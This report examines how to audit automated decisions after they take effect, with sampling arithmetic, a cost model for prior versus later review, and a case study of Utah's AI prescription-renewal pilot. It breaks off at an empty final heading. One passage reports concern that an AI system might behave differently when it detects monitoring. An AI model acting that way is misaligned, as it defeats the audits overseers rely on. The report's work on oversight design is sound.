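# Auditing a Sample of Automated Decisions After They Take Effect: When Later Review Is Enough and When Review Must Come First

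## How review after execution works, and what a sample can show

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out without a person approving that case. For example, a bank's software might block a card payment, a benefits agency's software might stop someone's allowance, or a platform's software might delete a post. Organisations that run such systems usually employ people to check the decisions, either before they take effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). Prior review of every case delays every decision and takes up reviewers' time even on the cases the software got right, which are usually the great majority. Later review causes no delay and lets reviewers check a sample instead of every case.

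The drawback is that wrong decisions also take effect. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the software errs, how much harm an error does, how much of that harm is reversible, and whether reviewers who find one error also find the others like it.

Government agencies faced the same problem long before AI, because they decide too many benefit claims for a second official to review each one. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended systematic quality checks for such claims in 1973, and its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) updates that advice. Much of what follows about sampling comes from this older practice, in which humans made the decisions.

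### The moments at which review can happen

Under the strictest arrangement, a person must approve each decision the software proposes before it takes effect. The software then makes no automated decision, though a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds is close to letting it decide. A hold before execution requires less work from the reviewer, because the decision waits for a fixed time and then takes effect unless somebody objects. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has something similar for disability benefits. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), the study behind the ACUS advice, describes a review that takes place after a decision is issued and before payments start, with 60 days in which the agency can correct the decision.

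Monitoring during execution makes sense only when execution takes time, as when a program sells a large block of shares in smaller batches or a software agent works through a long task. A person or another program watches and can stop the remaining steps, but completed steps remain in effect unless someone reverses them.

After a decision has taken effect, reviewers can check every case, check a sample, or wait for complaints. ACUS considers reviewing every case useful for agencies with few cases but impractical for those with many. How many cases to review is a separate choice from when to review them. SSA staff, for example, also review a random sample of cases before completion to check whether the evidence supports the drafted decision. An organisation can also change arrangements as evidence accumulates, as Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals does.

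Waiting for complaints is the cheapest way to review decisions, but it gives the least accurate picture of their quality. Ho and colleagues explain why appeals mislead an agency about how well it decides cases. People appeal the cases they expect to win, and people without money or a lawyer often do not appeal at all. Someone who wrongly received a benefit has no reason to complain, so an agency that learns only from appeals sees some of its wrong refusals and hardly any of its wrong grants. Automation may make this worse. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that an angry customer used to reach an employee who could pass the problem on, whereas people may not bother to protest to a system that they expect never to change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues,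 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who expected users to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

### Four uses of an audit

An audit of past decisions can correct the cases it examines, measure the error rate, improve the system and deter bad conduct. An audit design that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

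Sampling is worst at correcting errors. If reviewers open 5% of cases and recognise 80% of the errors in them, they correct only 4% of all errors. ACUS accordingly says that quality assurance systems are not primarily meant to correct individual cases, which is the role of appeals.

Measuring how often decisions are wrong requires a random audit, which draws cases by chance with known probabilities so that the result can be generalised to the cases nobody reviewed. The audit can be useful without leading to many corrections. Even one that finds no errors provides evidence about the error rate, and the arithmetic below shows how much.

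Improvement depends less on how many errors reviewers find than on whether they record the cause. The SSA's internal appeals body, the Appeals Council, mapped the issues that arise in 2,000 types of decision and listed 156 specific kinds of error in ten broad categories, each with its own numeric code. These codes let the agency see which errors kept recurring. According to Ho and colleagues, some persistent errors stemmed from ambiguous policy, and the agency rewrote the guidance. They also relay an argument from Jerry Mashaw, the legal scholar who wrote the report behind the 1973 recommendation. Mashaw argued that an agency that reviews every decision feels less pressure to repair its system because it is already correcting the errors one at a time. This supports sampling, but the argument rests on institutional habits, and a well-run agency could presumably review every decision and still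 repair its system.

Ho and colleagues prefer early review for human decision-makers, partly because an official who hears about a mistake months later has forgotten the case. This reason is weaker for software, because developers can rerun an old case as easily as a new one if someone kept the inputs and the version of the program. With generative AI, a rerun may still not reproduce the original decision, since, as Rao and colleagues note, an AI agent can produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice.

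Because software has no salary or reputation at stake, the threat of an audit can deter only people, such as the vendor who must pay for errors or the applicant who is considering entering false data. Research on Medicare payments has tried to measure how strong this effect is. Ho and colleagues warn that deterrence may also lead officials to take more care over the kinds of case they expect reviewers to sample and less over everything else. Rao and colleagues collect statements of a related worry from researchers and practitioners, that an AI system might behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it. Later review has a modest advantage here, because if the auditor draws the sample only after the decisions have taken effect, nothing at the moment of decision shows which cases a reviewer will open.

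### The arithmetic of a random sample

Suppose that the software errs in a share p of its decisions and that an auditor draws n of them at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for a few error rates, on the assumption that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| True error rate | 100 cases | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
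|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Reviewers miss some errors. If they recognise a share d of the errors in the sample (the reviewer detection rate), p in the formula becomes pd. With a 1% error rate and d at 0.8, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 cases drops from 95% to 91%.

The same formula, solved for p, gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent cases contain no errors, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate, because at any higher rate a sample of that size would be free of errors less than 5% of the time. For 300 cases, the bound is 1%. If reviewers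 miss a fifth of the errors in the cases they check, the detection rate d is 0.8 and the bound becomes 3/(nd), or 1.25%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits a medical example that shows how little a short clean record proves. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Bringing the bound down to the old agent's level would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives surgeons much the same warning, that a run of operations without a complication does not mean the technique is safe.

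The total number of decisions appears in neither formula, so three hundred reviewed cases with no errors support practically the same bound whether they come from ten thousand decisions or ten million. How well an organisation knows its error rate depends on the number of cases it reviews, so reporting "we audit 5%" says very little about it. The percentage does affect how many errors can be corrected and how many go unnoticed before the first is found.

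Winkler and colleagues argue against using an upper bound as the estimate in later calculations, which people are tempted to do because it seems cautious. In their example, one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound (3/n) as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using a best estimate that also draws on expert knowledge of the test gives 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious choice made the danger look smaller. In auditing, the mistake would usually have the opposite effect. Treating 3/n as the actual error rate in a cost comparison overstates the harm from automated decisions and so favours more prior review than the evidence supports. The comparison should use the expected error rate instead.

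All this assumes that reviewers can tell a right decision from a wrong one. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the correct answers for deployed systems are often late, expensive or never available. Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the answer. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, a problem known as selective labels. The value of d is also rarely known. An organisation can estimate it by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. Ho and colleagues suggest having reviewers check one another, and comparing decisions that reviewers passed as free of error with decisions that nobody reviewed. If appeal bodies send back both groups equally often, the review is catching little. Ho and colleagues also note that pressure to report good accuracy figures can make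 reviewers less strict, and that at one agency the standard weakened without any formal change.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

When 99% of decisions are right, reviewers checking a simple random sample spend 99% of their time on correct ones. ACUS lists this wasted effort as the method's main weakness. Auditors can concentrate the work in two ways.

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the cases into groups and draws at random within each, sampling more heavily from the groups that seem more likely to contain errors. The auditor can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all decisions. Suppose a tenth of all decisions concern complicated claims, and reviewers open 150 of those and 150 of the rest. They find 15 errors among the complicated claims (10%) and 3 among the others (2%). The raw count is 18 in 300, or 6%, which overstates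 the error rate because complicated claims make up half the sample but only a tenth of all decisions. The correct estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%.

In a targeted audit, reviewers open the cases that look risky, such as those with an unusual amount or a pattern that caused trouble before. They find more errors per hour than they would in a random sample. But the result can't show the overall error rate, because nobody knows how many errors are among the cases that looked fine. ACUS also warns that a selection built around known problems, whether a targeted audit or a stratified sample, can miss unknown ones. It therefore suggests using more than one method at a time. For example, reviewers could use a targeted audit to find errors and a small random audit to find what the targeting misses.

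### Errors that cluster

Caetano and colleagues describe human decision-makers as prone to fatigue, emotion, bias and self-interest, while a machine does exactly as instructed, at a scale no person could match. A tired official's mistakes are scattered across cases, but a program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case the rule applies to and may decide all the others correctly.

NarxCare, an American system that scores patients to help doctors spot concealed opioid addiction, illustrates the pattern, although doctors make the final decision. One warning sign is getting painkillers from several doctors. But cancer patients routinely see several doctors, and they made up 20% of the system's erroneous flags in a study that Caetano and colleagues cite from a press report.

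Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a month. It is wrong for all 200 people with some unusual combination of circumstances and right for everyone else, so its overall error rate is 0.2%. An auditor who draws 300 cases at random has a 55% chance of drawing none of the 200. The auditor would then find no errors and report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. That report would be correct, even though the error rate for those 200 people is 100%. To have a 95% chance of drawing even one of them, the auditor would need about 1,500 cases, and a reviewer who found only one error might well dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

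The rule of three requires independent cases, and a random draw from all the month's decisions supplies them however unevenly the errors are distributed. But the resulting bound applies to the average error rate, not to the rate in each group. The rule fails if the auditor draws decisions in clusters. Suppose faults strike whole daily batches, so that all the decisions in a batch are right or wrong together, and the auditor opens ten decisions from each of 30 batches and finds no errors. The auditor has looked at 300 decisions but has only 30 independent observations, so the bound is about 10%, not 1%. A clean sample from last month is also evidence only about last month's software. After an update, every decision in some category could be wrong from the first hour.

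Stratified sampling helps if the auditor already suspects which group the errors affect. In the example above, the first case sampled from the affected group would show the error. But thinking of the group beforehand is hard, and auditors are apt to overlook the same groups that the software's builders overlooked.

Clustering also makes errors easier to trace once one has been found. When an organisation discovers a faulty rule, it can describe all the affected cases and list them with a database query, whereas finding one mistake by a tired official is little help in finding the next. Reopening past decisions of the same kind after an audit has found an error is called a look-back. Look-backs make it easy to find clustered errors that are hard to find by sampling, and the next calculation depends on this difference.

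### When does prior review pay?

The simplified rule below was made for this comparison and does not come from a published source. It leaves out a good deal but shows which quantities matter. It uses the following terms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of decisions that are wrong | 1% |
| H | harm from one wrong decision that nobody corrects | to be found |
| d | reviewer detection rate | 0.8 |
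| c | cost of reviewing one case | $5 |
| w | cost of delaying one case | $1 |
| s | share of cases that reviewers open later | 5% |
| g | share of errors that someone eventually finds | 0.04 or 0.7 |
| r | share of the harm that is recoverable once someone finds the error | 0.9 |

Under prior review, every decision costs c to review and w in delay, and reviewers still miss some errors. The average cost per decision is c + w + pH(1 − d). Under later review of a sample, the average reviewing cost is sc. Errors take effect, and the organisation recovers part of the harm for those it finds, so the average cost per decision is sc + pH(1 − gr). Prior review is the cheaper arrangement when

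pH(d − gr) > c(1 − s) + w

The left side is the extra harm that prior review prevents, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. In the example, the right side is $5 × 0.95 + $1, or $5.75 per decision.

If an organisation corrects only the errors in its sample, and it opens 5% of cases and recognises 80% of the errors there, g is 0.04. Prior review is then worth its cost once the harm from an error reaches $5.75 / (0.01 × 0.764), or about $750. Decisions whose errors do less harm than that can take effect first and be reviewed later. If a discovered error triggers a look-back that raises g to 0.7, the break-even harm rises to $5.75 / (0.01 × 0.17), or about $3,400.

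If none of the harm were recoverable, the break-even point would be $719. In an organisation that corrects only sampled cases, making 90% of the harm recoverable barely raises it, to about $750, because a reversible decision stays in force if no one reopens it. Reversibility starts to matter when finding an error leads the organisation to go back to the cases it didn't sample. If that look-back is thorough enough, gr can even exceed d (0.9 × 0.9, for instance, is 0.81), and in this simple model prior review is then never worth its cost, however large the harm. That result doesn't apply where a single error can kill someone, because r for that error is zero.

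Other changes to the example are easy to work out. Where waiting is expensive, say $50 a case because a patient is without medicine, the break-even point for the organisation without look-backs goes up to about $7,200. Where the software errs in 10% of some identifiable group of cases, the point for that group falls to about $75, so it can make sense to hold back one group and let the others through. The estimate of p deserves care, for the reason that Winkler and colleagues give. After 300 clean cases the upper bound is 1%. An estimate that starts from no knowledge at all, treating every error rate as equally likely beforehand, comes to about 0.33%, and it puts the break-even point near $2,300 instead of $750. (Winkler and colleagues would object even to that starting point, since it gives half the initial weight to error rates above 50%.)

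The rule's most awkward omission is the price of the look-back. If that averages $1 per automated decision, the $3,400 falls to about $2,800, and if reviewers must reread every old file by hand, later review loses its advantage. The rule also combines costs that fall on different parties. An agency pays for its reviewers, while the person whose allowance stopped bears most of H, so an agency that counts only its own budget will set the threshold too high.

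### Errors before the first is caught

A look-back cannot begin until someone catches an error. If each error has a chance s of entering the sample, and reviewers recognise a sampled error with chance d, their chance of catching any given error is sd. On average it takes 1/(sd) errors to get the first catch. With s at 5% and d at 80%, that is 25 errors, including the one caught. At an error rate of 1%, the software has made about 2,500 decisions by then. Half the time the first catch comes by the 17th error, but about one time in twenty it comes after the 73rd. An organisation that investigates only after the third catch should expect about 75 errors by that point.

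The total also includes the errors the software makes during the detection lag, the time between a wrong decision and its discovery by someone able to correct it. At high volume, most errors occur during this lag. Software that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1% produces 100 errors a day and reaches its 25th in about six hours. If the reviewers work two weeks behind, another 1,400 errors follow before anyone discovers the first. Doubling the sample to 10% would prevent about 12 errors on average, while cutting the lag to one week would prevent 700. At 100 decisions a day, the software makes one error a day, so the two-week lag adds only 14 errors to the 25 needed for the first catch.

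The lag also affects r. Most decisions have a reversal window, the period in which undoing them is still practical. A review that arrives after the window has closed can inform later decisions but can't repair the one reviewed. For clustered errors, d also varies with the type of error. Reviewers who share a blind spot with the software's designers may recognise 80% of errors in general but none of the kind that matters, in which case they will miss all errors of that kind at any sampling rate.

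### Human review as volume grows

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece in the trade press, describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while its review team stays about the same size. The audited share falls from 10% to perhaps 5%, though it would fall to 2% if the team could still review only 100 cases a week. The article's conclusion that the control has weakened is only partly right. A random sample of 100 cases a week measures the error rate just as well at 5,000 decisions as at 1,000, and if the error rate is unchanged, reviewers should catch their first error just as soon. But the number of errors that occur before that catch rises from about 12 to about 62, and the share of errors that reviewers correct falls by four fifths.

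Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the NIST publication as one of scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts, and list it among the barriers that affect every kind of monitoring. Organisations struggle to fit human reviewers in as a system gains users and locations. The publication cites a warning from the literature that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring, and workshop participants pointed to the added cost wherever a human must take part. The evidence consists of notes from three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It establishes that practitioners meet the problem, but does not measure how quickly review falls behind or at what volume.

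One response is to have another AI model judge the decisions, and participants asked how that should fit with human annotation. The publication leaves open the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring. An automated judge can review every decision, which raises s to 100%, but if it rests on the same model or data as the software it checks, it may well share the faults, and its d for a clustered error could be close to zero. ACUS advises that AI tools in quality review should support staff judgement and not replace it. A small random sample for human reviewers would help here too, since it is the only way to learn which errors the automated judge misses.

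Rao and colleagues also leave open how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to events. Clustered errors are a reason to let events trigger at least some of the monitoring, because an update can create a new faulty group overnight and a quarterly audit could miss it for three months. Some participants worried more about what happens after a problem is found. They asked who can act on a finding, what the plan is when an anomaly appears, and whether there is a way to "backtrack" once harm has occurred. A look-back needs records of what the software received, which version ran and what it did, and those records must be searchable by cause. According to the same paper, logs in large AI systems are often scattered across separate components and hard to bring together.

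## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a planned move from prior to later review of AI prescription renewals. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. In the first phase, a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, doctors check every renewal afterwards, and in the third, they check only a sample.

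The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms of the pilot. The law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces that rule in Utah, agreed not to act against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company follows a detailed safety plan. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to run such experiments, supervises the pilot. Patients could use the service from January 2026.

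### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

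Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, what side effects the patient has had, what else the patient takes, and whether the patient has had any new illnesses, allergies or laboratory tests. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and patients get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician.

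The agreement's list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the same memo proposes laboratory tests for patients who take any of several listed drugs.

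Cases can reach a doctor in three ways. The software refers a case when it is too clinically complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists see a label on every AI renewal and can send any of these renewals back to a Doctronic doctor. They can do this in every phase, and they may catch things the chatbot can't. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that pharmacists, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

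### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the prescription goes out. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases each quarter and do a wider review each year. In the first two phases, they judge the software's history-taking, its screening for drug interactions and its reasoning about symptoms as well as the renewal itself. A second AI model also reviews every conversation.

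Press accounts differ from the agreement on two of these numbers. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company samples 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement, doctors review all of them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement set the number at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the agreement to be close to what Becker's reported. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move.

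The amendment makes phase one a much better test. If all 192 drugs were equally popular and each of the original 250 patients renewed one of them, about 50 drugs would never have come up. Real demand is uneven, so the number would be higher. A faulty rule for any of those drugs would have entered phase two unchecked. If the groups the state means are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before all nine have advanced, including 250 for the five blood thinners.

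The new count has a weakness because it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If the chatbot took a patient's history poorly, the mistake could affect all of that patient's renewals, so 250 prescriptions may represent fewer than 250 independent cases.

### What 250 or 1,000 cases can prove

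If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% by the rule of three. For 1,000 renewals, the bound is 0.3%. If doctors catch only 80% of errors, the bounds rise to 1.5% and about 0.4%. The 0.3% bound applies to the average error rate across all drugs. A drug class that makes up 3% of the 1,000 phase-two renewals contributes 30 cases, and even if doctors find no errors in them, the upper bound for that class is about 10%.

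However, Doctronic's agreement sets no score that the company must reach to enter phase two. It only lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. According to the office's FAQ, a company enters phase two only after meeting the benchmarks in its agreement, but in Doctronic's review schedule those benchmarks are headings without numbers. The office therefore has to use its own judgement to decide whether Doctronic can advance.

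Legion Health, a second company, must meet numerical targets for how often doctors agree with its AI. It renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but its agreement excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and controlled substances in general. Its software must hand over to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, a doctor reviews the first 250 requests before the pharmacy gets them, and agreement must be above 98%. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy gets them, and agreement must be above 99%. Monthly random samples follow, along with audits after incidents, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

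Legion can therefore pass with up to 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and up to 9 in the next 1,000. The table shows how high the true disagreement rate could be after each result, at the same 95% confidence as the rule of three.

| Result | Observed rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 (Legion just passes) | 1.6% | 3.6% |
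| No errors in 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 (Legion just passes) | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Software would pass the first test about one time in eight if doctors disagreed with 3% of its decisions, and would fail about one time in nine if they disagreed with 1%. A sample of 250 therefore separates good software from bad only roughly, and the larger second sample comes when the drugs are already reaching patients.

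Legion's figures all measure how often doctors disagreed with the AI, which may be higher or lower than its error rate. A doctor may object to a harmless renewal or approve a dangerous one, and a doctor who approves everything will agree with the AI every time.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results for Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second doctor found renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overcautious.

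Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept 655 of them and the second would accept about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither accepted on the information available. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, 87 of them unnecessarily. Fierce Healthcare calls the actual sample small but does not give its size. The size matters because 91% agreement in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 95%.

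The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good figures to advance. The results may still be correct, but Ho and colleagues found that this kind of pressure can make reviewers more lenient.

The 97% figure is also biased upward. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. Estimating how many bad renewals the first doctor accepted would require rechecking a random sample of the accepted renewals, as laboratories do with negative cervical smears.

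Even 97% is below the 98% that Legion must exceed. The comparison is a little unfair because Legion's drug list is much narrower, but it raises a question about the pass mark. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree on several renewals in a hundred, software can exceed 98% only when the cases are easy or the reviewers are lenient. A better test might count only the disagreements that a panel of independent doctors considers dangerous.

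Doctronic rates the seriousness of disagreements on a published scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious incidents. It also reports that outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

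### Information that the reviewer never sees

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had collected. If a patient's kidney function has worsened and the patient doesn't know or doesn't mention it, the chatbot's record shows no problem and the doctor will probably approve the renewal. Both prior and later review would miss this kind of error.

A Surescripts entry shows that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, while a full medical record may contain test results, blood pressure readings and a note that a specialist stopped the drug. In its May 2026 memo, the office considered requiring access to the full record, or else a free video appointment, before a renewal. It decided that Doctronic should recommend these but not require them, and should record why a patient declines. One reason was that a strict rule might shut out the people the service could help most, since by one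 estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The memo also argues that ordinary care is often no better informed. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little individual review. This is a fair point about the baseline, but the memo concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient in person, and missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

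The office proposed more checks for some riskier drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every renewal. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill, and the AI would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids. The memo recommended removing flecainide. The FAQ confirms that the state has removed it, along with butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

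These proposals keep some prior review for drugs where an error could do serious harm and let other renewals take effect without it. This suits a long and varied drug list better than one rule for every drug.

### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

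The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also says that several medical professionals vetted the plan before launch and that the office can change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks aren't met. The state invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

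The reply is convincing about phase one. While doctors approve every renewal, the AI makes no automated decisions, and stopping the pilot would mainly stop the collection of evidence. But the board objected to renewals without a doctor's judgement, which the later phases allow. The state answered that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which the agreement does not define in numbers.

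Other organisations have since focused on the transition to autonomous renewals. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any such move until independently validated evidence shows that these renewals are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the office in May that renewal involves too much individual judgement to treat as low-risk.

Relations between the board and the state have improved, at least officially. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that the two had set up a joint working group, which now receives new medical proposals for comment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, was still unhappy in July. He told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that the state had in effect informed the board it had no say.

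### Liability and scope creep

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, 2026) summarises a commentary on the agreement that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote for *JAMA Health Forum*. She acknowledged real safeguards but found little evidence from before the launch. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Mello also saw no plan for an independent evaluation, and she worried that patients would lose a useful prompt to see a doctor, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups.

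On liability, she objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for the system. The memo of May 2026 describes a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Its FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. This answers part of the objection, but no court has yet decided how responsibility divides between the company and the doctor whose name is on the prescription, as Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) in June.

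According to the FAQ, licensed professionals are responsible for the tool's work and must still meet their usual licensing standards. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several of those standards against a doctor who only lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the threat of losing a licence, which normally makes doctors careful about what they sign, is much weaker.

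Mello uses "scope creep" to mean that a vendor may change an AI system substantially after an institution has accepted it, without facing the scrutiny of the first approval. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already described such a change, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list once it has shown that the system is safe.

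Tuning the AI to escalate less would weaken the evidence from earlier reviews. Some cases it used to escalate would become renewals, and the 91% agreement rate was measured without them. Errors are probably most likely in these borderline cases, and 250 reviews of the more cautious version would prove little about them. The agreement's review schedule does not restart the count after an update. It could do so without much extra work if doctors reviewed only the newly approved kind of case in advance for a while. The office has said it is in no hurry for the AI to become less cautious.

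### Which errors a later review can undo

The chance to prevent harm from a wrong renewal shrinks after it reaches the pharmacy. Until the patient collects the drug, a phone call can cancel the prescription before it does any harm. After that, a doctor can tell the patient to stop taking the drug, which prevents the remaining doses but not the effects of those already taken. If a blood thinner is renewed for a patient who has started taking ibuprofen, and the patient has a serious bleed, reviewing the renewal afterward can help only other patients.

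The speed of review therefore matters as much as the share of cases reviewed. In its letter, the state promises that a clinician will look at each phase-two prescription soon after it goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline. A same-day check would catch many prescriptions before patients collect them, while a check two weeks later would catch very few. In phase three, doctors review renewals monthly. If renewals arrive evenly through the month and doctors review them at the end, the average patient with a 30-day supply will have taken half of it by then, and some will have taken all of it.

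Sampling adds a further delay. With a 5% sample, reviewers catch the first error after an average of 25 errors, as in the earlier example. At an error rate of 0.3%, the bound after a clean phase two, that would take about 8,300 renewals, or about 4,200 with a 10% sample. This delay is probably acceptable for vitamin D or a hay fever tablet, but much harder to accept for apixaban, where several of those 25 patients might be seriously hurt.

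Waiting can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions. But a chatbot that answers at midnight removes much of that friction even when a doctor confirms the renewal the next morning. A patient who asks a week before running out loses nothing by waiting for the doctor. Early in the pilot, the office reported on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of those measurements come in later phases.

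The cost of doctors' time is probably the stronger pressure to leave phase one. According to Becker's, Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. Checking a prepared file takes far less time than a visit, but $4 still doesn't pay for much of a doctor's time.

### The position in October 2026

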